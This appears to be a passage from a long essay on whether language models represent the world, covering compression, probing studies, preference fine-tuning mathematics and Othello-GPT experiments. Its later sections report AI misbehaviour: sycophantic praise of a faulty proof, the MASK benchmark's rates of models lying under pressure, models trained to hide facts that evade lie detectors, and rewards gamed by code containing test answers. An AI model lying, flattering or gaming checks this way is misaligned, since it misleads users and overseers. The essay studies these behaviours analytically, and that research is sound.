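Another version of the argument starts from data compression. Yetman cites Hutter (2005) and Delétang and colleagues (2024) for the principle that an optimal predictor of some data is also an optimal compressor of it. A compression program saves space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with predicted probability $P$ is $-\log_2 P$ bits long, which equals the predictive loss on that token. The length of the compressed text is therefore roughly the sum of the losses on its tokens. To recover the text, the recipient runs the same predictor and uses the code to select the actual token at each position.

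Suppose a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favored one. Writing down 1,000 tosses takes 1,000 bits. A predictor that counts heads compresses the record to an average of about 470 bits. Of these, 469 encode the randomness that would remain if the favored side were known, and 1 identifies that side. A predictor that only expects the last result to repeat, with a probability of 0.82, needs about 680 bits. Finding the hidden cause saves space, and a model that predicts ordinary text well must likewise have found many of the regularities in it.

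The writer Ted Chiang (2023) draws a more skeptical conclusion from compression. He compares a language model to a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the Web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail. In Chiang's view, a language model rarely repeats its sources exactly because it hasn't kept the exact words. He argues that its paraphrases, which look like new thoughts, are a side effect of the compression and don't indicate any ability to reason or understand.

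Yetman replies that compression may be how representations form, so it can't be an alternative to them. The coin example supports him, since a count of heads compresses the record of tosses by discarding their order and keeping what matters for predicting the next one. But his reply shows only that compression and representation are compatible. A JPEG of a cat saves space partly because neighbouring patches tend to have similar colours, and nothing in the file represents the cat. A compressor may exploit shallow regularities or deep ones, and we have to look inside it to find out which.

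The equivalence between prediction and compression also leaves out the size of the predictor, which the recipient needs to decode the text. A network large enough to store its whole training text could have almost no loss on that text without compressing anything, and the predictive loss does not penalize this. Training pushes a language model to find general regularities only to the extent that the text is too large and varied to store.

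### Belief states in small transformers

The theory of optimal prediction describes more precisely what a predictor has to keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested it on small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. A predictor sees only the tokens. Its best strategy is to keep a probability for each hidden state and to revise the whole list, called a belief state, after every token:

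$$
\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}
$$

Here $\eta$ is the current belief state, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing the token $x$. The denominator rescales the new probabilities so they add up to 1. In the coin example, the hidden states are the two coins, and seeing one head changes the belief state from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). "Belief" here just means a list of probabilities.

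One of the processes has three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities and corresponds to a point in a triangle. Together, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues used linear regression as a linear probe to predict the belief state from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer. The predicted points closely reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not simply imposed the pattern on the data. The fit also improved during training as the loss fell.

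The fractal doesn't settle whether the transformer represents belief states, because inputs with similar belief states in this process also have similar next-token probabilities. The pattern might reflect only the information used to predict the next token. A different process can separate the two possibilities. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a model that didn't retain the first bit would predict the second just as well, but it would predict the third no better than chance.

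For this process, distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances that Shai and colleagues measured in the transformer, while distances between next-token forecasts accounted for only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next forecast but would affect later ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that next-token training can produce states that track a hidden process. The probe succeeded only when it used the activations of all layers together, which suggests that the information is spread across them.

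Theory doesn't guarantee this result for transformers. The relevant theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and must keep everything they will need later in their internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis that their experiments support. The processes they used had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, a full belief state would need more numbers than a layer has activations, and nobody knows which parts a model would keep. They also did not test whether the transformers update their belief states according to the formula. The experiments show that the activations meet the information criterion for a representation, but leave open whether they meet the use criterion.

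### What the theorems about concepts and agents prove

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem that is meant to apply to language in general. They assume that hidden concepts, such as the topic or sentiment of a passage, generate both the context and the next token. From this and several further conditions, they derive

$$
f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c \mid x)] + b
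$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of final-layer activations for the context $x$. The term in brackets lists the logarithm of the probability of every possible combination of concepts, given that context, and $A$ and $b$ are constants. If the equation holds, the activations are a linear function of what the context reveals about the concepts. That would explain why linear probes so often work, and why adding a vector to the activations can change one concept in the output.

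These results are called identifiability theorems because they state when one can recover hidden variables from observed data. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that concepts generate the text, that the next token doesn't depend on the context once the concepts are given, and that the model has learned the true probabilities. They call the concepts human-interpretable, but the mathematics doesn't ensure that a person would recognise them.

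Another condition is that a single token changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The coin example violates this condition, and the conclusion fails there too. One toss puts the probability of the heads coin at either 0.9 or 0.1. The odds in favour of the heads coin are $9^{10}$ to 1 after 15 heads and 5 tails, and $9^{20}$ to 1 after 20 heads. The best forecast is almost exactly 0.9 in both cases, so a model can make it without distinguishing them in its final activations.

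Liu and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theorem on the LLaMA-2 and Pythia language model families. For each of 27 concepts, they compared the weights of a linear probe with the direction in which activations change when only that concept changes. The weights and the direction were closely aligned when both were for the same concept, and much less aligned when they were for different concepts. The result fits the theorem, but it is a weak test of the theorem's assumptions, because both measurements came from the same examples and would probably agree to some extent even if the assumptions were false.

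The "good regulator" theorem from control theory (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves far less than its supposed conclusion, that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. A controller that takes the same action in every state meets this requirement without modeling anything.

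Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result of their own. They consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of up to $n$ steps, in an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The agent may fall short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction $\delta$ on any of these goals. By a world model, they mean an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another. They show that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover such a model with an error of at most

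$$
\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between goals and see which it pursues. If a robot can go to either of two rooms and heads for the left one, its choice is evidence that it is more likely to succeed there, and many such choices narrow down the probabilities. For an action that works half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error in the estimate is at most 0.24 if the goals have up to 11 steps, and 0.024 if they have up to 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method worked well even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

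This theorem doesn't apply directly to a base model. Pretraining scores each prediction separately, and the predictions don't affect the text that follows, so the model doesn't need to pursue goals over many steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action can be optimal without containing any information about these probabilities. Their proof also assumes a full view of the world, while text gives only a partial one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial views. The theorem is more relevant to models that later training has turned into capable agents. Richens and colleagues point out that even then, it shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

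### From "would help" to "was built"

Nearly all of these results concern optimal or nearly optimal performance. Real language models are not optimal, and Shai and colleagues list how this affects belief states as an open question. Tracking any one thing usually lowers the loss very little. If an internal model of the subway saved 2 bits on one token in every ten million, the average loss would fall by 0.0000002 bits, and many other changes to the weights would lower it more. We should therefore expect language models to represent mainly features that matter often, or that matter a great deal when they come up.

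A simple rule may also capture most of the benefit. Consider a predictor that looks only at the last five coin tosses and assigns a probability of about 0.89 to whichever result was more common. Its expected loss is 0.49 bits, compared with 0.47 for a predictor that counts every toss of a long record, so it achieves about 96% of the possible reduction. It tracks the coin, but crudely, since five tails in a row will mislead it no matter how many heads came before. Once a network has found this rule, replacing it with a better one would reduce the loss only slightly, so training puts little pressure on the network to change.

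Two models with the same loss can work differently inside. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It perfectly predicts sequences of two random bits and a third that depends on them, but linear regression doesn't recover the belief states from its activations. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a network to store its information in this form, so the fact that the trained transformers did is a finding about training. Models with low loss can also differ in more serious ways. One may predict routes through a city well even though its map of the streets is incoherent.

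The order in which training finds solutions also matters. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. The network first memorised its training examples, so it answered those correctly but did badly on new ones. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn a general method, and then it discarded the memorised answers. If the researchers had stopped training early, the network would have been a look-up table. The experiment supports the means-to-an-end argument insofar as the general method eventually replaced memorisation, but developers usually run a language model through its training text far fewer times.

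### Maps from word counts

The geometry that researchers find in activations may come from something as simple as how often words occur together. Before large language models, engineers built word vectors, lists of numbers fitted to the words that tend to appear near each word. Liu and colleagues cite Mikolov and colleagues (2013) and Pennington and colleagues (2014) for the well-known finding that the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is roughly the same as that between "king" and "queen", even though engineers had not labelled any words by gender or royalty.

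A short calculation shows how a map could arise in the same way. Imagine a set of towns, and suppose that when a text mentions the town at position $x$, the probability that the next town it mentions is the one at position $y$ falls with the square of the distance between them:

$$
P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right)
$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$
-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = x\cdot y - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2
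$$

The last term is the same for every possible next town, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The remaining terms give each next town a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ plus a constant. The last step of a language model computes this kind of score for each token by multiplying the final activations by that token's weights and adding up the results. A model can therefore predict these texts perfectly if its activations after a town's name contain the two map coordinates and the number 1.

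The result is stronger under one of Liu and colleagues' conditions, which is that the weights for the different towns are varied enough. The final activations of any perfect predictor must then be a linear function of the coordinates. As long as the towns don't all lie on one line, a linear probe could recover the map, even though the model was trained only on sequences of town names. Real texts are messier because they also mention towns together for reasons such as trade, fame or a shared football league.

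The word statistics contain the map because people tend to write about nearby places together, so the map is part of what the model learns from the statistics rather than a by-product. The calculation shows how reducing the loss transfers the map to the activations, which provides a mechanism for step 3 of the representational explanation. Step 4 also holds in this example, because the coordinates determine the forecasts, and changing the coordinates would make different towns more likely to come next.

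The calculation does undermine the further inference that a model with a map-like pattern in its activations can reason about space. This imaginary model can predict which town a text will mention next, but it can't plan a route. Its activations also follow the word counts wherever these differ from the geography. If two neighbouring towns on either side of a closed border rarely appear in the same text, the model would place them far apart. Such pairs are a useful test, because a language model that places them close together must have learned their locations from something other than how often texts mention them together.

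## What does preference fine-tuning add to the explanation?

The calculation about towns and the other arguments from prediction apply to base models. Most people use models that have also had post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by preference fine-tuning, which rewards answers that raters like. Preference fine-tuning could strengthen the link between a model's success and its tracking of the world, weaken it, or leave it unchanged.

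### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose a user asks a model to check a proof that contains a mistake. The model writes two answers. Answer A points out the mistake, and answer B praises the proof. A rater marks the one they prefer. Developers collect such comparisons for many prompts.

In the older method, they use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number called its reward. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

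$$
P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}
$$

If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a probability of 0.5. If B's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, as in pretraining.

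If 73% of raters overlook the mistake and prefer the praise, a well-trained reward model will give B a reward 1 higher than A's. Whether the proof is correct affects the rewards only if it affects what the raters choose.

### Rewards with a penalty for change

The developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards. If they did nothing else, the model could drift towards strange texts that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In practice this is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but for simplicity we can treat it as the base model. Training tries to maximise

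$$
\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}
$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the base model and the tuned model give to a whole answer $y$. The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight.

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

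$$
\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}
$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal result is the base probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward.

In the proof example, suppose the base model gives the accurate answer a probability of 0.8 and the praise 0.2. The accurate answer gets a reward of 0, the praise gets 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The accurate answer keeps its weight of 0.8, while the praise's weight becomes $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65, so the model now usually praises the faulty proof. If the raters had noticed the mistake and the rewards had been reversed, the probability of the accurate answer would have risen from 0.80 to about 0.97.

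If the base model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero, however high the answer's reward. But a smaller $\beta$ allows very large changes in the probabilities of other answers. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one answer relative to another by about 22,000.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula shows that the reward equals $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant. If we put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, the constant cancels, and the penalty for one comparison is

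$$
-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)
$$

where $y_+$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_-$ is the other one. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.5 to the rater's choice. With the tuned probabilities of 0.65 for the praise and 0.35 for the accurate answer, it gives 0.73 to a preference for praise, which matches the raters.

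### What could change inside the network

These formulas describe how the outputs change, but different changes inside a network could produce the same outputs. Fine-tuning might build new representations, in which case step 3 of the representational explanation continues after pretraining. It might change which of the base model's existing representations affect the answer, which would be a change in step 4. Or it might alter only style, such as politeness and layout, without affecting whether answers are correct. Each hypothesis could be true of only some features.

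In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less abusive. Each layer of the model contains a small network, and each unit in that network adds a fixed vector to the activations, in proportion to how strongly the unit responds to the input. Using a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, the researchers found 128 of these vectors that pointed in the probe's direction, many of which made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting a suitable multiple of one of them from the activations near the end of the network reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

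Lee and colleagues then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed, and the toxic vectors were still in the network. Small changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that the units controlling these vectors responded less. When the researchers made seven of the units ten times more sensitive, the score went back up to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

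Part of this account was too simple. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, who led the first study, examined GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set only the toxic units to their average activations after DPO, which produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all units pushed less in the toxic direction and the others pushed more, but the total push was lower.

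Yang and colleagues tested this by copying the new activations of all the units that had shifted away from toxicity into the base model. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and achieved most of DPO's reduction in the other two. Both studies support the idea that DPO redirects what the base model already contains, though they disagree about how it does so. Lee and colleagues suspect that the adjustments are so small and widespread because DPO penalizes departing from the base model. But toxicity is mainly a matter of wording, so these results don't settle what DPO does to a model's information about the world.

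### Truth stays, refusal changes

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how Llama and Mistral base models and their post-trained versions represent the truth of statements. They calculated a "truth direction" for each model by subtracting its average activations on false statements from those on true ones. On the tuned Llama model's activations, a probe using the base model's direction classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe using the tuned model's own direction. Across six sets of statements, the accuracy of the two kinds of probe differed by at most four percentage points.

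Du and colleagues also added or subtracted the base model's direction in the tuned model's activations. This changed the tuned model's answers of "true" and "false" about as much as using its own direction did. Post-training left the direction nearly unchanged, but the direction may represent something that only correlates with truth in these simple statements, as with the probes that failed on "not".

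Refusal was different, because post-training changed the internal state that controls it. Du and colleagues also calculated a refusal direction for each model, from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The tuned Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so post-training didn't create the behaviour from nothing.

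For individual facts, the same token positions and layers mattered before and after post-training. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

### When the answer ignores what the model contains

A model may carry information about a feature and still answer as if it didn't. To study this, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He measured performance with d′, a score that is 0 for guessing and negative if the judgments tend to be reversed. A d′ of 1 means the judge correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, about 76% of the time.

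Probes distinguished the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The models' answers were often close to chance or worse, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. The probes alone are weak evidence of representation, because simple word counts separated the texts just as well. Comparing the models before and after post-training is more informative.

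Laubrock copied middle-layer activations between two versions of Apertus, an open model. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version had a d′ of 0.43 and the version after supervised fine-tuning had −0.04. Replacing the base version's activations for the summary with the fine-tuned version's made no difference, but replacing those for the question that followed lowered its d′ to −0.42. At that depth, fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers, the activations for the text did contribute to the change in Apertus, but not in a second model.

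Post-training had the opposite effect on judgments about negated statements, such as the statement that a city is not in a given country. Probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected them. This counts against the hypothesis that post-training changes only style, since a change of style would not affect whether answers are correct.

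It is less clear how much of this is due to preference fine-tuning. For models whose developers released a version after each training stage, most of the change in judging authorship came from supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage, then was −0.46 after preference fine-tuning and −0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In one version of OLMo 3, however, a decline on chat messages appeared only at the preference stage. Other researchers can't repeat this part of the study exactly, because Laubrock can't share the texts, which are private or under copyright. They can repeat the main analyses of the negated statements, which are public.

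Fine-tuning can also teach a model to weigh familiar features in a new way. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 fictional buyers. One buyer, for example, chose between flats using random weights for features such as size and ceiling height. The model's later choices followed the new weights closely, with a correlation of 0.84. Its reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used, although the training examples never stated the weights. GPT-4o presumably already had information about ceiling heights, and learned how much they should count. This was supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers did not examine the activations.

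### Is alignment superficial?

Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which format to use with people. In support, they showed that 1,000 examples were enough to train a base model to follow instructions well. Other researchers objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. The two sides disagreed partly because words like "knowledge" and "abilities" are vague.

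*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task using a model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model.

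On a set of school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of the largest base model tested to 72.2%. No base model scored above 30% without help. Pretraining was essential, since the best accuracy reached with a smaller model was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained ones.

The base model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to achieve its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making abilities the base model already had easy to access. They acknowledge that the post-training data included the training problems for this test, which may account for part of the effect.

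These results are evidence that post-training needs to add little information, but they don't show that its effects are small or confined to style. The instruction "State the opposite of what is true" has only 34 characters, or at most 272 bits, and would make a reliable model useless. Similarly, Laubrock found that adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved a model's judgments about AI authorship for newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed them for chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship were different.

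### Approval and truth

Preference fine-tuning rewards a model for using accurate information when raters prefer true answers, which they often do. But if raters prefer a false answer, as in the example of the proof, the model is rewarded for not using that information. It may still have an internal state that tracks the mistake, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant representation.

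Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models change their answers to appeal to different audiences. One would expect this if raters reward agreement, but the finding alone doesn't show that preference fine-tuning caused the behaviour.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict themselves under pressure. They wrote 1,500 prompts that gave a model a reason to assert something false, for instance in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent reply as its belief. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that reply. By this measure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, Grok 2 in 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

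Models trained with more computing power answered neutral questions more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends more on design choices and fine-tuning than on the abilities a model gains in pretraining. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the prompts often amount to instructions to mislead, so the test may measure obedience more than approval-seeking. The study also inferred the models' "beliefs" from their answers rather than from their internal states.

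Comparing what a model says with what its activations contain would be more direct. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show how difficult this is in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to hide something. One model concluded in its written reasoning that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French. When asked directly, it said it had no information about her gender.

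Cooney and colleagues then tested three lie detectors that use activations or the probabilities of the model's answers. The detectors' median accuracy was between 81% and 85% when the original versions of these models lied because a prompt told them to, but between 50% and 65% on the models trained to lie. Guessing gives 50%. A fourth detector, which used the models' written reasoning, still reached 82% on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

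A model trained to say something false may also have no internal state that contradicts what it says. It may have learned only to give a certain reply to a certain question. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Claiming that a model "knows" the truth but was trained to say otherwise therefore requires evidence of the hidden state besides the false answer.

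### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Developers now train leading models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in addition to prediction and preference fine-tuning. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. Training rewards the successful attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely.

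This changes the objection that nothing in training rewards truth, because a flattering wrong answer in mathematics or programming now gets no reward. However, the check covers only the result, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right number gets the full reward, as does a program that contains the answers to the tests. The method also does not directly help with questions that nobody can check automatically, such as whether a poem is good or a political forecast is wise.

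Researchers disagree about whether preference fine-tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. The formula for the ideal result seems to favour the second view, because it only multiplies probabilities that the base model already gives. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that rate to more than 99%. Someone who saw only the first attempt before and after training would think the model had gained a new ability. If the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, a training run with 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of producing a success to reward.

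But the formula treats each problem separately and assumes a fixed starting point, while a network uses the same weights for every problem. Practice on easier problems can raise the probability of steps that also occur in solutions to harder ones, so the network may begin to produce solutions it almost never produced before. The idea of an "existing" ability is also unclear. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, and in that sense any base model can already write any proof. To test the claim, one must specify how many attempts, or how much help, the base model may have.

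Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed one such limit. They counted an ability as superficial if retraining only a model's output layer could produce it. Retraining that layer was not enough for good results in mathematical reasoning, so by this standard fine-tuning for it was not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to draw out what a model contains, since other methods reach higher scores with much shorter programs.

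Their own figures are consistent with both views. The SmolLM3 base model scored at most 58.4% in mathematics with any method they tried, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. The difference could be new ability, or it could be ability the base model already had that none of the programs they found could draw out. The comparison also doesn't separate the stages of post-training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to compare a model immediately before and after that stage, on problems absent from both sets of training data, and give the earlier version a large but fixed number of attempts.

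## What was found inside small models whose world is fully known?

Outsiders rarely know exactly what text a commercial language model was trained on, and nobody can list everything that might affect its answers. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a small model on an artificial world, such as a board game. They know the true state of the game after every move, so they can label the data for a probe accurately. They choose which games the model trains on, so they can hold some back. When they change the model's activations, the game's rules determine what it should output.

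### A model that saw only lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so a disc can change colour more than once during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the data stated that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours or that discs change colour. The main training set contained 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides played random legal moves.

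The model was trained only to predict the next token, as in pretraining on text. Because the moves were random, no model could predict which legal move would come next, but it could learn to exclude the illegal ones. Suppose that 40 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A model that divides its probability evenly among all 40 squares has a loss of about 5.3 bits, while one that divides it evenly among the 10 legal squares has a loss of about 3.3 bits, which is 2 bits lower. To reach the lower loss, a model must distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

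Othello-GPT's top-ranked move in new games was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. A second version, trained on about 112,000 games between human players, ranked an illegal move first 5.17% of the time.

The model can't have done this by storing every possible game. Even with only five legal moves at each turn, there would be about 95 trillion ways to play the first 20 moves. Li and colleagues also tested the idea directly by training a new model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games from training, yet the model's error rate on test games was only 0.02%.

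The test rules out a look-up table of whole games, but some simpler methods would pass it. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the model may have seen some of the test positions in games that reached them by other moves. It could also have learned rules about a few neighbouring squares from games with the other three openings, and these rules would work just as well after C5.

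### Reading the board and changing it

To find out whether Othello-GPT tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes for each layer, each classifying one square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes were much more accurate, with an error rate that fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, or about one wrong square per board. On the untrained network, they were wrong about 26% of the time.

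The researchers then changed the activations to see whether the model used this information. If the disc on E6 was white, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black, and let the network continue from there. They repeated the change at every layer from the fourth to the last, because the next layer could otherwise draw on the earlier moves and restore the original colour.

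Turning one disc black makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, Li and colleagues took the $N$ moves to which the model gave the highest probability. They counted each illegal move on this list, and each legal move missing from it, as an error. Over 1,000 tests, the average was 0.12 errors per board. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94% of the tests had none. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68, because the model's predictions still fitted the original board.

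Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can produce, such as ones with two separate groups of discs. These tests averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. Statistics about which moves tend to follow which sequences can't explain this result, since no sequence of legal moves leads to such a board.

Kenneth Li's essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) illustrates the experiment with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves as they play Othello, and after a while it starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends then find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the discs in their last game. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

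The interventions also show that the state can be wrong, as Harding's third criterion requires. After an intervention, the state marks a disc as black when it is white in the game, and the model's moves fit the mistaken colour. These tests don't show whether the model's own rare illegal moves come from a mistaken board.

Li and colleagues used the same technique to find which squares matter for a particular move. They changed the colour of each disc in turn in the model's internal representation and measured how much the probability of the move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the model trained on human games, which makes sense if it had learned something about good play.

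### Did the probe do the work?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts that she was not impressed at first. Othello-GPT's activations might contain only a compressed copy of the list of moves. The probes, unlike the model, were trained on examples of correct boards, so a sufficiently powerful non-linear probe could itself have learned to work out the board from the moves, even if the model had not.

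One reply is that the same kind of probe couldn't work out the board from an untrained network's activations, even though they also retain some information about the moves. This is not decisive, because training might store the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use. The interventions are better evidence because they show that the model itself uses the information, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out in answer to a similar worry. But the same complicated probe had guided every change to the activations, so it was still unclear in what form the network stored the board.

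Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, settled much of this by relabelling the squares. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". "Mine" means black on one player's turns and white on the other's. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached about 75%.

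The relabelling matters so much because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum can detect this either-or pattern, so a linear probe for "black" fails even when the network stores the board in a simple form. Relative labels also mean the network needs only one version of the rule for legal moves, since a move must trap the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the attention mechanism that drew information only from every second move, which is a way to tell the two players' moves apart.

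Changing the internal board also became much simpler. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", the researchers added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors per board, slightly fewer than the older method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the internal board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

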